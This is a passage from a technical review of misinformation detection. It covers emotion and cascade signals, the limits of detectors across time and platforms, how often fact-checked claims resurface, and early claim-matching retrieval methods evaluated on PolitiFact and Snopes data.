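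To test the emotion features alone, the researchers trained a small neural network on them without the text. The table gives its macro-F1 on two datasets. Weibo-20 has 6,362 posts, about half of them fake. RumourEval-19 has 446 English posts from Twitter and Reddit, labelled fake, real or unverified.

| Features | Weibo-20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio used by Ajao and colleagues | 0.524 | 0.185 |
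| Emotion of the post | 0.573 | 0.290 |
| Emotion of the replies | 0.754 | 0.296 |
| Emotion gap | 0.746 | 0.332 |
| All of Zhang and colleagues' features | 0.759 | 0.337 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 on Weibo-20, so the post's emotion is a weak clue and nearly all the useful information comes from the replies. On RumourEval-19, even the full set of features is barely useful, since guessing at random among the three labels would score about 0.31. That test also contained only 81 posts.

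The replies are informative partly because some readers already know or suspect that a post is false. Under the post about the Japanese prime minister, one wrote "Don't readily believe in rumors!" A detector that uses the anger in such replies relies on the readers' judgement, much as an automated fact-checker with leaked evidence relies on a journalist's. If a false post convinces everyone who reads it, there will be no such replies to use.

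The link between emotion and fake news also varies between languages and platforms. On Weibo, happy posts with angry or disgusted replies were more common among fake news than among real news. In the English data, joyful fake posts mostly drew joyful replies, and did so more often than joyful real posts. *MPPFND* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that emotions in comments differed clearly between true and fake claims on X and Reddit but hardly at all on YouTube.

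Detectors usually combine emotion with the text itself, and adding emotion then improves them modestly. Adding all of Zhang and colleagues' emotion features to BERT raised its macro-F1 on Weibo-20 from 0.900 to 0.915. A stronger detector that already used the replies improved from 0.913 to 0.932.

### Spread

An author can rewrite a post or open a new account, but has much less control over how other people share it. *A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020) gives this as a reason to study the pattern of sharing, because a deceiver would have to influence the behaviour of many users to change it.

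Researchers describe this pattern as a cascade, the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) lists the usual measurements. Size is the number of users in the cascade, depth is the length of its longest chain of reshares, and breadth is the largest number of users at the same distance from the original post. Structural virality is the average distance between two users in the tree:

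$$\nu=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the size and $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between users $i$ and $j$. If nine people share a post directly from its author, $\nu$ is 1.8. If the same ten people form a single chain, it is about 3.7.

The best-known study of such trees is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), which used about 126,000 Twitter cascades of rumours that fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. False stories also spread more broadly. According to infoDOCKET's *Fake News Travels Six Times Faster Than the Truth on Twitter* (2018), they were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the accounts' age, activity and follower numbers.

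The size, depth and breadth of a cascade depend on one another, so larger, deeper and broader cascades do not by themselves show that false stories have a recognisable shape. Suppose that each person who shares a story leads, on average, to $r$ further shares, with $r$ below 1. The expected size of the cascade is then $1/(1-r)$, and the expected number of people at depth $k$ is $r^k$. If $r$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected size grows from 2 to 5 and the expected number of people at depth five rises from 0.03 to 0.33, although the story spreads by the same mechanism.

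Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) tested this possibility on the same Twitter data by comparing true and false cascades of equal size. The reported differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), if a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could have told them apart by how they spread. The method can find differences where they exist, because cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in structure after controlling for size.

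False stories still produce larger cascades, which fits the idea that people are simply more likely to pass them on. Some finer differences may also remain. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) studied individual retweets instead of whole cascades, and its findings about how sharing changes over a cascade's lifetime held up after controlling for cascade size.

Many true stories also become popular, so the larger average size of false stories' cascades is a poor basis for judging one post. Rosenfeld and colleagues, again using Vosoughi and colleagues' data, tried to predict whether a rumour was true from the size, depth or breadth of its cascade. Using any of these measurements was not noticeably better than guessing without any information.

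More elaborate classifiers use the cascade in greater detail. Liu and Wu (2018) treated the spread of a story as a sequence and analysed it with two kinds of neural network: a recurrent one, which processes a sequence step by step, and a convolutional one, which picks out short patterns within it. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead broke each cascade into small pieces and counted them. They removed all text, times and identities, and then proceeded in three steps:

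1. Give every account a tag. In one version, the tag records roughly how many people retweeted directly from that account. In the other, it records roughly how many accounts that user follows on Twitter.
2. Combine each account's tag with the tags of its neighbours in the tree to make a new tag, and repeat this for a set number of rounds.
3. Count how often each tag occurred in any round, and give the counts to a classifier.

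In symbols, the tag of account $v$ after round $i$ is

$$\tau_i(v)=H\big(\tau_{i-1}(v),\ \text{sorted tags } \tau_{i-1}(u) \text{ of all neighbours } u\big)$$

where $H$ assigns a different label to each different combination. After one round, a tag describes an account and its immediate neighbours, and after two it also covers their neighbours.

For cascades of at least 600 accounts, the best F1 without any information was 0.16. Using only the shape of the cascade raised it to 0.27, and adding the number of accounts each user followed raised it to 0.77. Rosenfeld and colleagues take the last result as evidence that cascade structure reveals whether a rumour is true.

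That conclusion is too strong. With no rounds of combination, the second version had only counts of users who follow few, some or many accounts, and no information about who retweeted whom, yet it still scored 0.68. Most of its success therefore came from the kind of users who shared a rumour, and their arrangement in the tree added 0.09. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Juul and Ugander, who found little difference in structure but did not rule out a difference in who does the sharing.

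### Waiting for a post to spread

Replies and cascades become available as signals only once people react to a post, and by then some of the harm may have happened. In the data behind *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022), cascades on average lasted about 34 hours and contained about 60 tweets, about 57 of which nobody passed on any further.

Small cascades of true and fake stories also look much alike. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) measured structural virality on Weibo and found that it was below 2 for about 97% of both true and fake stories with fewer than ten retweets. Most posts don't spread much further, and only 4% of cascades in the Twitter data that Rosenfeld and colleagues used reached 25 accounts.

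They tested early detection by cutting their cascades off at different times. Using only the first hour of sharing, their method beat all the simpler measurements of complete cascades, and after 24 hours it reached 89% of its final score. This is encouraging, but every cascade eventually reached at least 600 accounts. Someone watching a platform in the first hour doesn't know which posts will grow that large, and would have to apply the method to every post.

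Reposting makes the delay worse because each new post of a claim starts a new cascade. If another page had copied the shark caption a month later, its cascade would have begun with a single account, even though Snopes had explained the rumour more than a year before. A platform could combine the cascades of all posts that make the same claim, but it would first have to identify those posts, which is most of the work of claim matching.

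Outsiders also can seldom see a cascade directly. Vosoughi and colleagues had to reconstruct who had retweeted from whom, using Twitter's complete, non-public record of who followed whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) shows, with data from Twitter and Bluesky, that such reconstruction greatly changes which users appear influential. Nobody can check which version is right, because there is no record of the true paths.

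### New years, new sources, new platforms

Most experiments shuffle a dataset before dividing it, so a detector trains on posts from the same months as the test posts. In real use, it can train only on earlier posts. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by training on older posts from Weibo-20 and testing on the most recent fifth. The score of BERT with their emotion features fell from 0.915 to 0.734, and that of the stronger detector fell from 0.932 to 0.805. Adding the emotion features still helped in this test, but by at most 0.03, far less than either drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to changes in topics and writing styles over time.

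A change of source can reduce a detector's performance more. In *MCFEND*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) trained BERT with Zhang and colleagues' emotion features on Weibo-21, a later collection of 9,128 Weibo posts. The detector had an F1 of 0.943 on Weibo-21. They then tested it on 817 items of fake news from a Chinese government-backed fact-checking platform, which covers messaging apps, video platforms and other sources as well as Weibo. The F1 fell to 0.470, and the detector missed 35% of the fake news.

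The fall in F1 probably exaggerates the problem. Li and colleagues describe all 817 items as fake. In a test with no real news, the F1 for the label "real" is 0 if the detector uses that label even once, so the average over the two labels cannot exceed 0.5. The share of fake items the detector missed, a third, is better evidence, and it is high for a detector that had seemed to make very few mistakes.

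Li and colleagues later built a larger dataset of 23,974 items in three groups. The first came from nine organisations that check Chinese-language news. For the second, they took English stories with known labels, searched Google News for the most similar Chinese article, and gave it the English story's label. Some of those labels may be wrong, since the closest Chinese article to an English hoax could be a report that debunks it. The third group was Weibo-21.

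On the first two groups, the detector trained on Weibo had an accuracy of 57% and 34%. Most of the items in these groups are fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been about 94% and 86% accurate. Training on all three groups raised the detector's macro-F1 on the whole dataset to 0.916. Within the first two groups, however, its macro-F1 was only 0.514 and 0.545, not far above the 0.48 and 0.46 that the always-fake program would get. More varied training data helped, but much of the overall score may come from learning which sources contain mostly fake news.

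A link between spread and falsehood on one platform may not hold on another. Zhao and colleagues collected reactions to claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. On YouTube, a fake claim and the reactions to it averaged 304 items, against 146 for a true one. On Reddit, the averages were 322 for fake claims and 331 for true ones, so a detector that had learned to treat heavy engagement as a sign of falsehood would have gained nothing there.

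Zhao and colleagues then built a detector that analyses a claim's text and the reactions to it on all three platforms, learning separately how reactions work on each. Its F1 on a balanced test set was 0.705. A version of GPT-4o, which the researchers classed as a content-only method, scored 0.694. Judging by the accuracies they report, the test set held about 500 claims, so the difference is roughly five claims. Adding reactions made a larger difference to BERT, raising its F1 from 0.663 to 0.705. Reactions therefore provide some useful information, but a capable language model can make up most of the difference without them.

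### Choosing which posts to check

These signals are still useful because they require no archive or evidence. A style classifier can therefore score a post as soon as it appears, and its errors matter less if a flag only means that a person should review the post.

Przybyła's style classifier had an overall accuracy of 81% on new websites. Suppose a detector has that accuracy on both false and true posts, and 100 of 10,000 posts are false. It would flag 81 false posts and 1,881 true ones. Only about 4% of the flagged posts would be false, so a platform that deleted them all would mostly delete true posts. But a fact-checker who read only the flagged posts would find 81 of the 100 false ones by reading about a fifth of all the posts.

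Even if spread can't separate true posts from false ones, it helps in choosing which posts to check, because it shows which are reaching many people and so which errors would do the most harm. Readers who know the subject can also warn of errors in their replies. A post that looks important is still worth checking if it scores low, since this kind of detector has almost no signals to use when a falsehood is calmly worded and few people have shared it.

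## Claims that come back, and what matching them requires

A post that has no useful signals for a fake-news detector may still contain a claim that a fact-checker checked long ago. A resurfaced claim is one that circulates again after a fact-checker has examined it. How useful claim matching can be depends largely on how common resurfaced claims are.

### How often claims return

The most direct figure for how often false claims come back is from a 2019 report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, cited by Sheng and colleagues. It found that about 12% of the false claims on Chinese social media were "old", meaning that someone had already debunked them. This figure is also the hardest to assess, because Sheng and colleagues don't explain how Xinhua chose the claims or decided that a new post repeated an old one.

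Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, arrived at nearly the same number, 11.7%, but they were counting something else. They collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and analysed those from March 2020 to March 2022. A program turned the claim in each fact-check into a sentence embedding $e$, and linked two fact-checks $i$ and $j$ if

$$\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}>0.875$$

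The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers grouped fact-checks that were linked, directly or through others, into clusters and treated each cluster as one claim. At this threshold, 11.7% of the fact-checks shared a cluster with at least one other.

The share depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 32.4% at 0.8 to 7.1% at 0.9. To check their choice of threshold, the researchers had people read the least similar pair in each of 100 clusters, and 93 of the pairs were about the same claim. So the program seldom merged different claims, but the check didn't measure how many repeats it missed.

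Quelle and colleagues describe the 11.7% as more than 21,000 claims that fact-checkers examined more than once, but that number seems to count fact-checks rather than claims. The clusters had 2.52 members on average, and the paper's analysis of how claims change covers 8,362 clusters, which comes to about 21,000 fact-checks. The first fact-check in each cluster didn't repeat earlier work, so about 7% of all the fact-checks examined a claim that someone had already examined.

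In 56% of the linked pairs, the two fact-checks appeared within a week of each other, which suggests that several organisations were checking the same rumour at once rather than an old claim returning. Only about a third were more than three weeks apart. But a claim that does return may never get a second fact-check, because the first one still answers it. The researchers also removed near-identical fact-checks by the same organisation. Their figure is a reasonable measure of duplicated work, but it could be well above or below the rate at which old claims return.

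Shin and colleagues (2018) tracked 17 political rumours on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 American presidential election. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025) report in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* that 11 of the 13 false rumours kept coming back and none of the four true ones did. A summary of the study, *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2019), adds that the rumours surged around election day and then stopped abruptly. Old rumours often returned with small additions, such as a trending hashtag, and their storylines tended to become more exaggerated, so a program that looks for the old wording could miss them.

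Seventeen rumours from one election are too few to generalise from. Kauk and colleagues repeated the analysis on 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated, using 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. They counted a day as a peak if it had more tweets about the story than any day in the week before or after, and at least a tenth as many as the story's busiest day. Sixty-three of the stories, or 51%, had more than one peak.

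Falsehood mattered less than Shin and colleagues' results suggested. A story's rating, entered as a simple scale from false to true, did not predict how many peaks the story had. Stories rated in the middle, such as "mostly false" or "half true", tended to have more peaks than clearly true or clearly false ones. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation in the number of peaks. It is therefore worth searching an archive for true and half-true claims as well as false ones.

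| Study | What it counted | Result | Had a fact-checker already examined the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, cited by Sheng and colleagues | False claims on Chinese social media | About 12% were old | Yes |
| Quelle and colleagues | Fact-checks in 95 languages | 11.7% shared a claim with another | In about 7% of all fact-checks |
| Shin and colleagues | False rumours in one election | 11 of 13 came back | Not necessarily |
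| Kauk and colleagues | Widely shared stories | 51% had more than one peak | Not necessarily |

The first two percentages are close by coincidence, since one is a share of false claims and the other a share of fact-checks. The last two are much higher partly because they cover rumours with enough tweets to study. Kauk and colleagues included only stories with at least 3,000 tweets, and a second peak could have come before the fact-check. For someone handling suspicious posts, the most useful figure would be the share that an existing article could settle. Xinhua's figure is the closest to that, but it covers only one country, in or before 2019.

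After a debate or major speech, PolitiFact often publishes a report that links some of the politician's statements to its earlier fact-checks. Shaar and colleagues gathered these reports for 78 events between 2012 and 2019 and found 768 pairs of statement and fact-check, about ten per event. They also note that Donald Trump had repeated one claim more than 80 times.

### What counts as a match

Shaar and colleagues' definition of claim matching as a ranking problem can be written as a formula. Let $V$ be the set of verified claims in the archive, and let $R(q)$ contain those that can help verify the input claim $q$ or part of it. A system gives each verified claim $v$ a score $s(q,v)$, and its ranking is perfect if

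$$s(q,v)>s(q,v')\quad\text{for every } v\in R(q)\text{ and } v'\in V\setminus R(q)$$

The formula doesn't specify what belongs in $R(q)$. Shaar and colleagues deliberately don't give a formal rule for when a verified claim helps, and instead trust the links that professional fact-checkers made.

Shaar and colleagues argue, with examples from political debates, that claim matching differs from three kinds of sentence comparison that programs could already do. Paraphrase detection decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, textual entailment decides whether one must be true if the other is, and semantic similarity scores how close their meanings are.

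The easiest example is "Richard Nixon released tax returns when he was under audit." PolitiFact's verified claim matches it word for word, so any of the three programs would find it. Small changes would make matching harder. If the speaker had said that Nixon did *not* release his returns, the sentence would contradict the verified claim, so it would be neither a paraphrase nor entailed, but the same article would still settle whether it was true. If the speaker had named Gerald Ford instead, the two sentences would remain very similar, but an article about Nixon's taxes would not help check the claim.

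In a harder pair, the input claim is "Hillary wants to give amnesty", and the verified claim is that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders." Both concern Clinton's immigration policy, which an article about the second claim would have to discuss. But they share little wording, and neither entails the other, since a politician could offer legal status to immigrants already in the country and still want strict border controls.

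Another speaker said that people with "tremendous medical difficulty", in many cases contagious, were "pouring in". The matching verified claim is that "2,267 caravan invaders" had tuberculosis, HIV, chickenpox and other health problems, which is much more specific than the input claim. Evidence for the verified claim would partly support the input claim, but showing that the number was invented would not prove that no sick people had arrived.

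The last example is a statement about Trump, whom the speaker calls only "he". The speaker alleges that Trump supported the American action in Libya and wanted the country's leader, Moammar Gadhafi, "taken out", after once doing business with him. PolitiFact had already fact-checked two relevant claims. The first is that Trump was "on record extensively supporting the intervention in Libya." The second is that he let Gadhafi put up an elaborate tent on his estate near New York when nobody else would let him stay. Each helps to check a different part of the statement, and their verdicts could differ. The first claim can't entail the whole statement, because it doesn't mention any business with Gadhafi.

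A program could handle the Libya example by splitting the statement in two and replacing "he" with "Trump", which would bring the task closer to ordinary paraphrase detection. Splitting wouldn't help match the amnesty claim to the open borders claim, because both are already short and simple. That pair is the best evidence that the task goes beyond comparing meanings, but it is also the most doubtful match, because PolitiFact's verdict on open borders wouldn't settle whether Clinton wanted an amnesty. A reader would have to find the relevant facts in PolitiFact's article and draw a separate conclusion.

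### Two collections of matched claims

Shaar and colleagues built two datasets to test matching systems, one from PolitiFact and one from Snopes. The PolitiFact dataset contains the 768 pairs from debates and speeches and an archive of 16,636 verified claims to search. Each verified claim comes with the title and full text of its article. The researchers used 614 pairs to train their systems and 154 to test them.

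The Snopes dataset contains 1,000 tweets, 800 for training and 200 for testing, and an archive of 10,396 verified claims. The tweets came from links in fact-checking articles to tweets that might be making the claim in question, and unsuitable ones were removed by hand.

Shaar and colleagues read 100 of the PolitiFact pairs and judged that 48% were too different in wording for simple string comparison, which looks for nearly identical text. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 38% and 58%. Even at the low end, a program that recognised only near-copies would miss a large part of what politicians repeat.

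They also measured word overlap in every pair. Their measure weights the words in each text, giving rare words more weight, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts.

| Word overlap above | PolitiFact pairs (of 768) | Snopes pairs (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 55 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 201 | 504 |

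PolitiFact has more pairs that are almost identical, but nearly three quarters of its pairs have a similarity score of 0.25 or less, compared with about half of the Snopes pairs. Shaar and colleagues therefore expected Snopes to be the easier dataset. They also found that the tweets made more sense on their own than sentences from the middle of a debate.

Another reason to treat Snopes as the easier test is that many of the tweets its articles link to are probably examples of the rumour that Snopes set out to check. Each tweet must have existed before the article took its final form. A system that matches such a tweet to its article has connected the article with its own source material. The PolitiFact pairs are closer to a claim really resurfacing, because the statement came from a later event and a journalist linked it to an earlier fact-check.

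Some of the Snopes matches are also questionable. One tweet by Senator Elizabeth Warren called for affordable, gender-affirming health care and asked people to oppose a Trump administration plan. It is matched to the claim that Warren had said, in effect, that taxpayers must fund sex reassignment surgery. The tweet is evidence of what Warren actually said, not a repetition of the claim about her, so the Snopes article is relevant to it in a different way than it would be to a tweet repeating the claim.

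Because the datasets rely on journalists' links, a system would also lose marks if it ranked first a helpful PolitiFact article that the reporter hadn't linked to. Every input claim in both datasets has a match, so neither can be used to test how a system handles a claim that nobody has checked.

### Whether the other methods already handle old claims

Sheng and colleagues' data show that the other two methods also deal with old claims. They took the posts for their matching dataset from collections built for fake-news detection, including one by Zhang and colleagues, because fact-checkers had determined which posts were fake. Annotators then found at least one relevant fact-checking article for each of 11,934 posts, so researchers had already been training detectors on fact-checked claims.

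The detectors lacked the fact-checking article. Training turns thousands of labelled posts into numerical weights but doesn't preserve the reasons behind each label. If an old hoax returns in similar words, the detector may well give it a high score, but it can't show the user who examined the hoax or what they found.

Kauk and colleagues suggest that platforms could treat a story's reappearance as a warning sign. Their results make it a weak one, because a story's rating explained little of how often it came back. A platform would also have to recognise that the new posts repeated the old story, and once it had, it could look up the fact-check instead.

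An evidence-based checker comes closer to reusing an old verdict. It can check the claim again from scratch, which wastes effort but may turn up newer facts. If it can search the web, it may also find the original fact-check, as GPT-4o often did in DeVerna and colleagues' tests. But the standard procedure handles the fact-check like any other document and has no step for deciding whether it examined the same claim. The system may therefore combine the journalist's verdict with weaker sources or overlook it.

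### A separate task or a step in fact-checking

Shaar and colleagues argue that matching needed attention "of its own right", whether it ended up inside an automated fact-checking system or as a tool for journalists. Hassan and colleagues had included it as a step in their automated system in 2017, but Shaar and colleagues point out that Hassan's team gave little detail about this step and didn't evaluate it.

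In 2020, Shaar and colleagues argued for a standalone tool on grounds of speed and trust. They cited research from 2014 which found that some viral claims had more than half their spread in the first ten minutes. No journalist can investigate a claim that quickly, but a program can search an archive of fact-checks in time. It could even let an interviewer challenge a politician during a live broadcast. Shaar and colleagues thought journalists would not trust a machine's own verdict enough to do this, but could stand behind a colleague's published article.

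The opposing view is that matching is evidence retrieval from a smaller collection of documents. A fact-checking article is a trusted document, like an official report, and finding it is useful only because someone then uses it to judge the claim. DeVerna and colleagues built such a system, which retrieved summaries of PolitiFact articles and had language models produce the verdicts.

Which view is more convincing depends on how broadly one reads "help verify". PolitiFact's article on sharks and COVID-19 vaccines reports that none of the approved vaccines contained squalene. That fact would help someone check a claim that squalene in those vaccines causes autoimmune disease, although the article examines a different claim. On a broad reading, the article is therefore a match, and the opposing view is correct, because the system has found evidence but the verdict still has to be worked out.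 The same applies to the pair about amnesty and open borders.

On a narrow reading, an article matches only if it examined the input claim or part of it. The system then has to recognise the same claim in different words, which is a different problem from finding relevant facts, and a match can supply a verdict as well as evidence. Shaar and colleagues' definition also allows the broad reading, in which a relevant article is enough. But the time savings they promise depend mostly on the narrow one, because a journalist who gets back a merely relevant article still has most of the checking to do.

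## The first ranking methods

The first thorough tests of claim matching date from 2020. Shaar and colleagues searched for verified claims that matched debate statements and tweets, while Vo and Lee (2020), in *Where Are the Facts?*, searched for fact-checking articles about tweets with pictures. People could already look up a topic or a person in Google's Fact Check Explorer, but it ran on ordinary Google search and handled long claims poorly. These experiments used language models that are now very old, so the scores below show how the field began.

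### Searching in two stages

Comparing a post carefully with every article in an archive of many thousands takes too long, so both teams divided the work:

1. Before any post arrives, the program builds an index that lists, for each word, the articles that contain it.
2. When a post arrives, first-stage retrieval uses the index to score the articles quickly and keeps the best few dozen.
3. The program makes slower, more exact comparisons between the post and each of these candidates.
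4. A reranker combines the results into one score per candidate and sorts the list again.

The usual first stage is BM25, a formula that rewards shared words. In a widely used version, the score of a document $d$ for an input claim $q$ is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the archive, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, and $f_t$ is how often $t$ occurs in $d$. The length of $d$ is $|d|$, and $L$ is the average document length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word, but by less each time, and it is smaller for long documents, which contain more words of every kind. Common settings are $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$.

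Take the caption about half a million sharks and the COVID-19 vaccine, and suppose that 20 articles in an archive of 10,000 contain "sharks" and 1,000 contain "vaccine". The logarithms are then 6.19 and 2.30. If an article of average length has "sharks" three times and "vaccine" five times, these two words contribute

$$6.19\times\frac{3\times2.2}{3+1.2}+2.30\times\frac{5\times2.2}{5+1.2}\approx9.7+4.1=13.8$$

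An equally long article about vaccines and autoimmune disease might have "vaccine" ten times and never mention sharks. It would get only 4.5.

BM25 does not take the meaning of words into account. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020 English* (Shaar, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tweet about Bernie Sanders's "Epic Comeback To Win Nevada". BM25's first result was a claim about a professor's "snappy comeback" to female students, and its second was about the Nevada Athletic Commission and a boxing match. The correct claim wasn't in the top three.

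Sentence embeddings are meant to solve this problem. The program ranks the verified claims by how similar their embeddings are to the input claim's, using the same cosine similarity as Quelle and colleagues. With only two numbers per sentence, the similarity of $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ is

$$\frac{3\times4+4\times3}{5\times5}=0.96$$

and that of $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Two sentences can score highly without sharing a word, provided that the model has learned to place them close together.

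Shaar and colleagues combined both kinds of score with RankSVM, a method that learns from pairs of candidates. Each candidate has a list of features $x$, such as its BM25 score and its cosine similarity. For every input claim in the training data, RankSVM compares a correct candidate $x^+$ with a wrong one $x^-$. It looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum\max\big(0,\;1-w\cdot(x^+-x^-)\big)$$

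The sum penalises every pair in which the correct candidate doesn't score at least 1 higher than the wrong one. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the correct article has a BM25 score of 0.6 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a wrong one has 0.9 and 0.3, with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With weights of 1 and 1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.2. The correct article ranks higher, but by only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8. With weights of 1 and 3, the totals are 3.0 and 1.8 and the penalty disappears. Training on this pair therefore raises the embedding's weight, while training on a pair in which the wrong article merely has a similar topic would lower it. Shaar and colleagues used a version of RankSVM that can also learn curved relationships between the features and the score.

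### Scoring a ranked list

Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, depends on how far down the list a user must read to reach the first correct result. If $r_q$ is the rank of that result for input claim $q$, and there are $|Q|$ input claims, then

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

An input claim with no correct result in the list adds 0 to the MRR sum. If the correct articles for three posts are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the MRR is $(1+\frac12+\frac15)/3=0.567$. HIT@k is the share of input claims with at least one correct result in the first $k$. In this example, HIT@3 is 2/3, because two of the three posts have their article in the first three places, and HIT@1 is 1/3. The MRR is higher than HIT@1 because it also counts correct articles below first place.

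Mean average precision, or MAP@k, also takes account of further correct results. For one input claim with $R$ correct articles in the archive, average precision is

$$\text{AP@}k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(i)\,c(i)$$

where $c(i)$ is 1 if the result at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of correct results among the first $i$. MAP@k is the average over all input claims. With one correct article per post, as in the example, MAP@5 equals the MRR of 0.567, and MAP@3 is 0.5 because the article at rank 5 no longer counts. If a post has two correct articles, at ranks 1 and 4, its reciprocal rank is a perfect 1 but its AP@5 is $(1+\frac24)/2=0.75$.

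Shaar and colleagues suggest looking at the first three to five results for a journalist working live, who can skim only a short list. Longer lists suit someone who has more time and cares most about not missing anything.

### Words against embeddings

On PolitiFact, Shaar and colleagues compared the input claims with three texts: the title of each article, the verified claim and the article's body.

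| Method | Text searched | MRR | HIT@3 | HIT@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Title | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.535 |
| BM25 | Verified claim | 0.435 | 0.472 | 0.629 |
| BM25 | Body | 0.565 | 0.614 | 0.811 |
| BM25 | All three | 0.526 | 0.614 | 0.772 |
| BERT | Verified claim | 0.268 | 0.299 | 0.496 |
| Sentence-BERT | Verified claim | 0.395 | 0.393 | 0.582 |
| Sentence-BERT | All three | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.756 |
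| Reranking of BM25's top 100 | All three | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.819 |

Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT trained further on pairs of sentences so that it gives similar sentences similar embeddings. Plain BERT often gave completely unrelated claims high similarity scores. To use Sentence-BERT on whole articles, the researchers compared the input claim with every sentence of the body and kept the four highest similarity scores. A small neural network combined these four scores with the input claim's similarity to the title and to the verified claim.

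Most of BM25's best score came from the choice of text to search. Searching article bodies instead of verified claims raised its MRR by 0.130, and Sentence-BERT improved by a similar amount when it was also given the titles and bodies. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to longer texts being more likely to contain the speaker's words. For example, the verified claim about open borders doesn't include the word "amnesty", but its article may well include it.

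When both methods searched the same verified claims, BM25's lead was only 0.040. Part of that lead probably comes from how the methods handle names and numbers. The embeddings of a claim about Nixon's tax returns and one about Ford's may be close together, whereas BM25 gives the rare word "Nixon" a high weight. Vo and Lee found a similar pattern in their tests, and suggest that a model can pick up irrelevant information when it compresses a whole text into one list of numbers.

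Sentence-BERT had also not been trained to match claims. Shaar and colleagues tried training BERT for the task, but the results were poor, probably because they had too few examples. Pairing their 614 training examples with everything in the archive gave about ten million pairs, nearly all of them mismatched.

Simple word counts had already worked well a year earlier at Logically, a company that collects news. In *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks*, Adler and Boscaini-Gilroy (2019) grouped similar claims from 2,000 sentences of news. With weighted word counts, 62.9% of the grouped claims belonged to their group's main news story, compared with 60.7% for Google's sentence embeddings, which took almost four times as long. They still chose the embeddings because these grouped more claims, 726 against 533. Their test did not cover the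 search for existing fact-checks.

Combining BM25, which matches words, with embeddings helped Shaar and colleagues because the two methods fail on different claims. BM25 easily finds a statement that a politician repeats almost word for word, while embeddings have a better chance when the wording changes. The reranker received each candidate's score and rank from both methods. The ranks are useful because BM25 adds up a score for every word, so long statements tend to produce higher scores than short ones.

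The gain on PolitiFact was small. Judging by the published percentages, the test had 127 distinct input claims, and reranking put a correct result first for 68 of them, compared with 62 for BM25 alone. Much of that difference could be due to chance.

### The limit set by the first stage

A reranker can't recover an article that the first stage has left out. BM25 on article bodies placed a correct PolitiFact claim in its top 50 for 81.1% of input claims. For the remaining 18.9%, even a perfect reranker given those 50 candidates would return nothing but wrong answers. Each input claim with a correct candidate adds at most 1 to the sum in the MRR formula and every other adds 0, so

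$$\text{MRR after reranking }k\text{ candidates}\;\le\;\text{HIT@}k\text{ of the first stage}$$

With 50 candidates, the reranker could reach an MRR of at most 0.811, and it reached 0.600. Of the 0.400 shortfall from a perfect score, 0.189 came from correct claims that the first stage missed, and 0.211 came from the reranker placing wrong candidates above correct ones. Better retrieval and better reranking could therefore have raised MRR by about the same amount.

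Reranking only the top 20 had the same limit. It raised HIT@1 from 0.488 to 0.512 but left HIT@20 at 0.740, because it only reordered the same 20 candidates.

A longer list raises the limit but takes more time and gives the reranker more wrong candidates that it may rank above the right one. On PolitiFact, the MRR rose from 0.586 with ten candidates to 0.608 with 100, then fell to 0.605 with 200.

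### Tweets that appear in the articles

On Snopes, BM25 did better even before reranking, as Shaar and colleagues had expected from the greater word overlap. Searching titles and verified claims together gave an MRR of 0.664, against 0.543 for the best embedding method. Reranking the top 50 results raised MRR to 0.788 and HIT@1 from 0.558 to 0.693.

These figures don't quite fit the procedure the researchers describe. BM25 had a correct claim in its top ten for 81.4% of tweets, but after those ten were reranked, the share was 86.9%. Reordering the same ten claims cannot change that share, so either the reranker received candidates from elsewhere or the figures contain an error. Some of the gain from 0.664 to 0.788 may therefore come from a better list of candidates.

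Shaar and colleagues didn't use the bodies of Snopes articles in these tests because the articles quote the tweets word for word, so a search would have found each tweet inside the article it was supposed to match. They tried deleting the quoted tweets, but the scores were still unrealistically high, so they gave up the experiment. An article that discusses a tweet probably repeats some of its wording outside the quotation.

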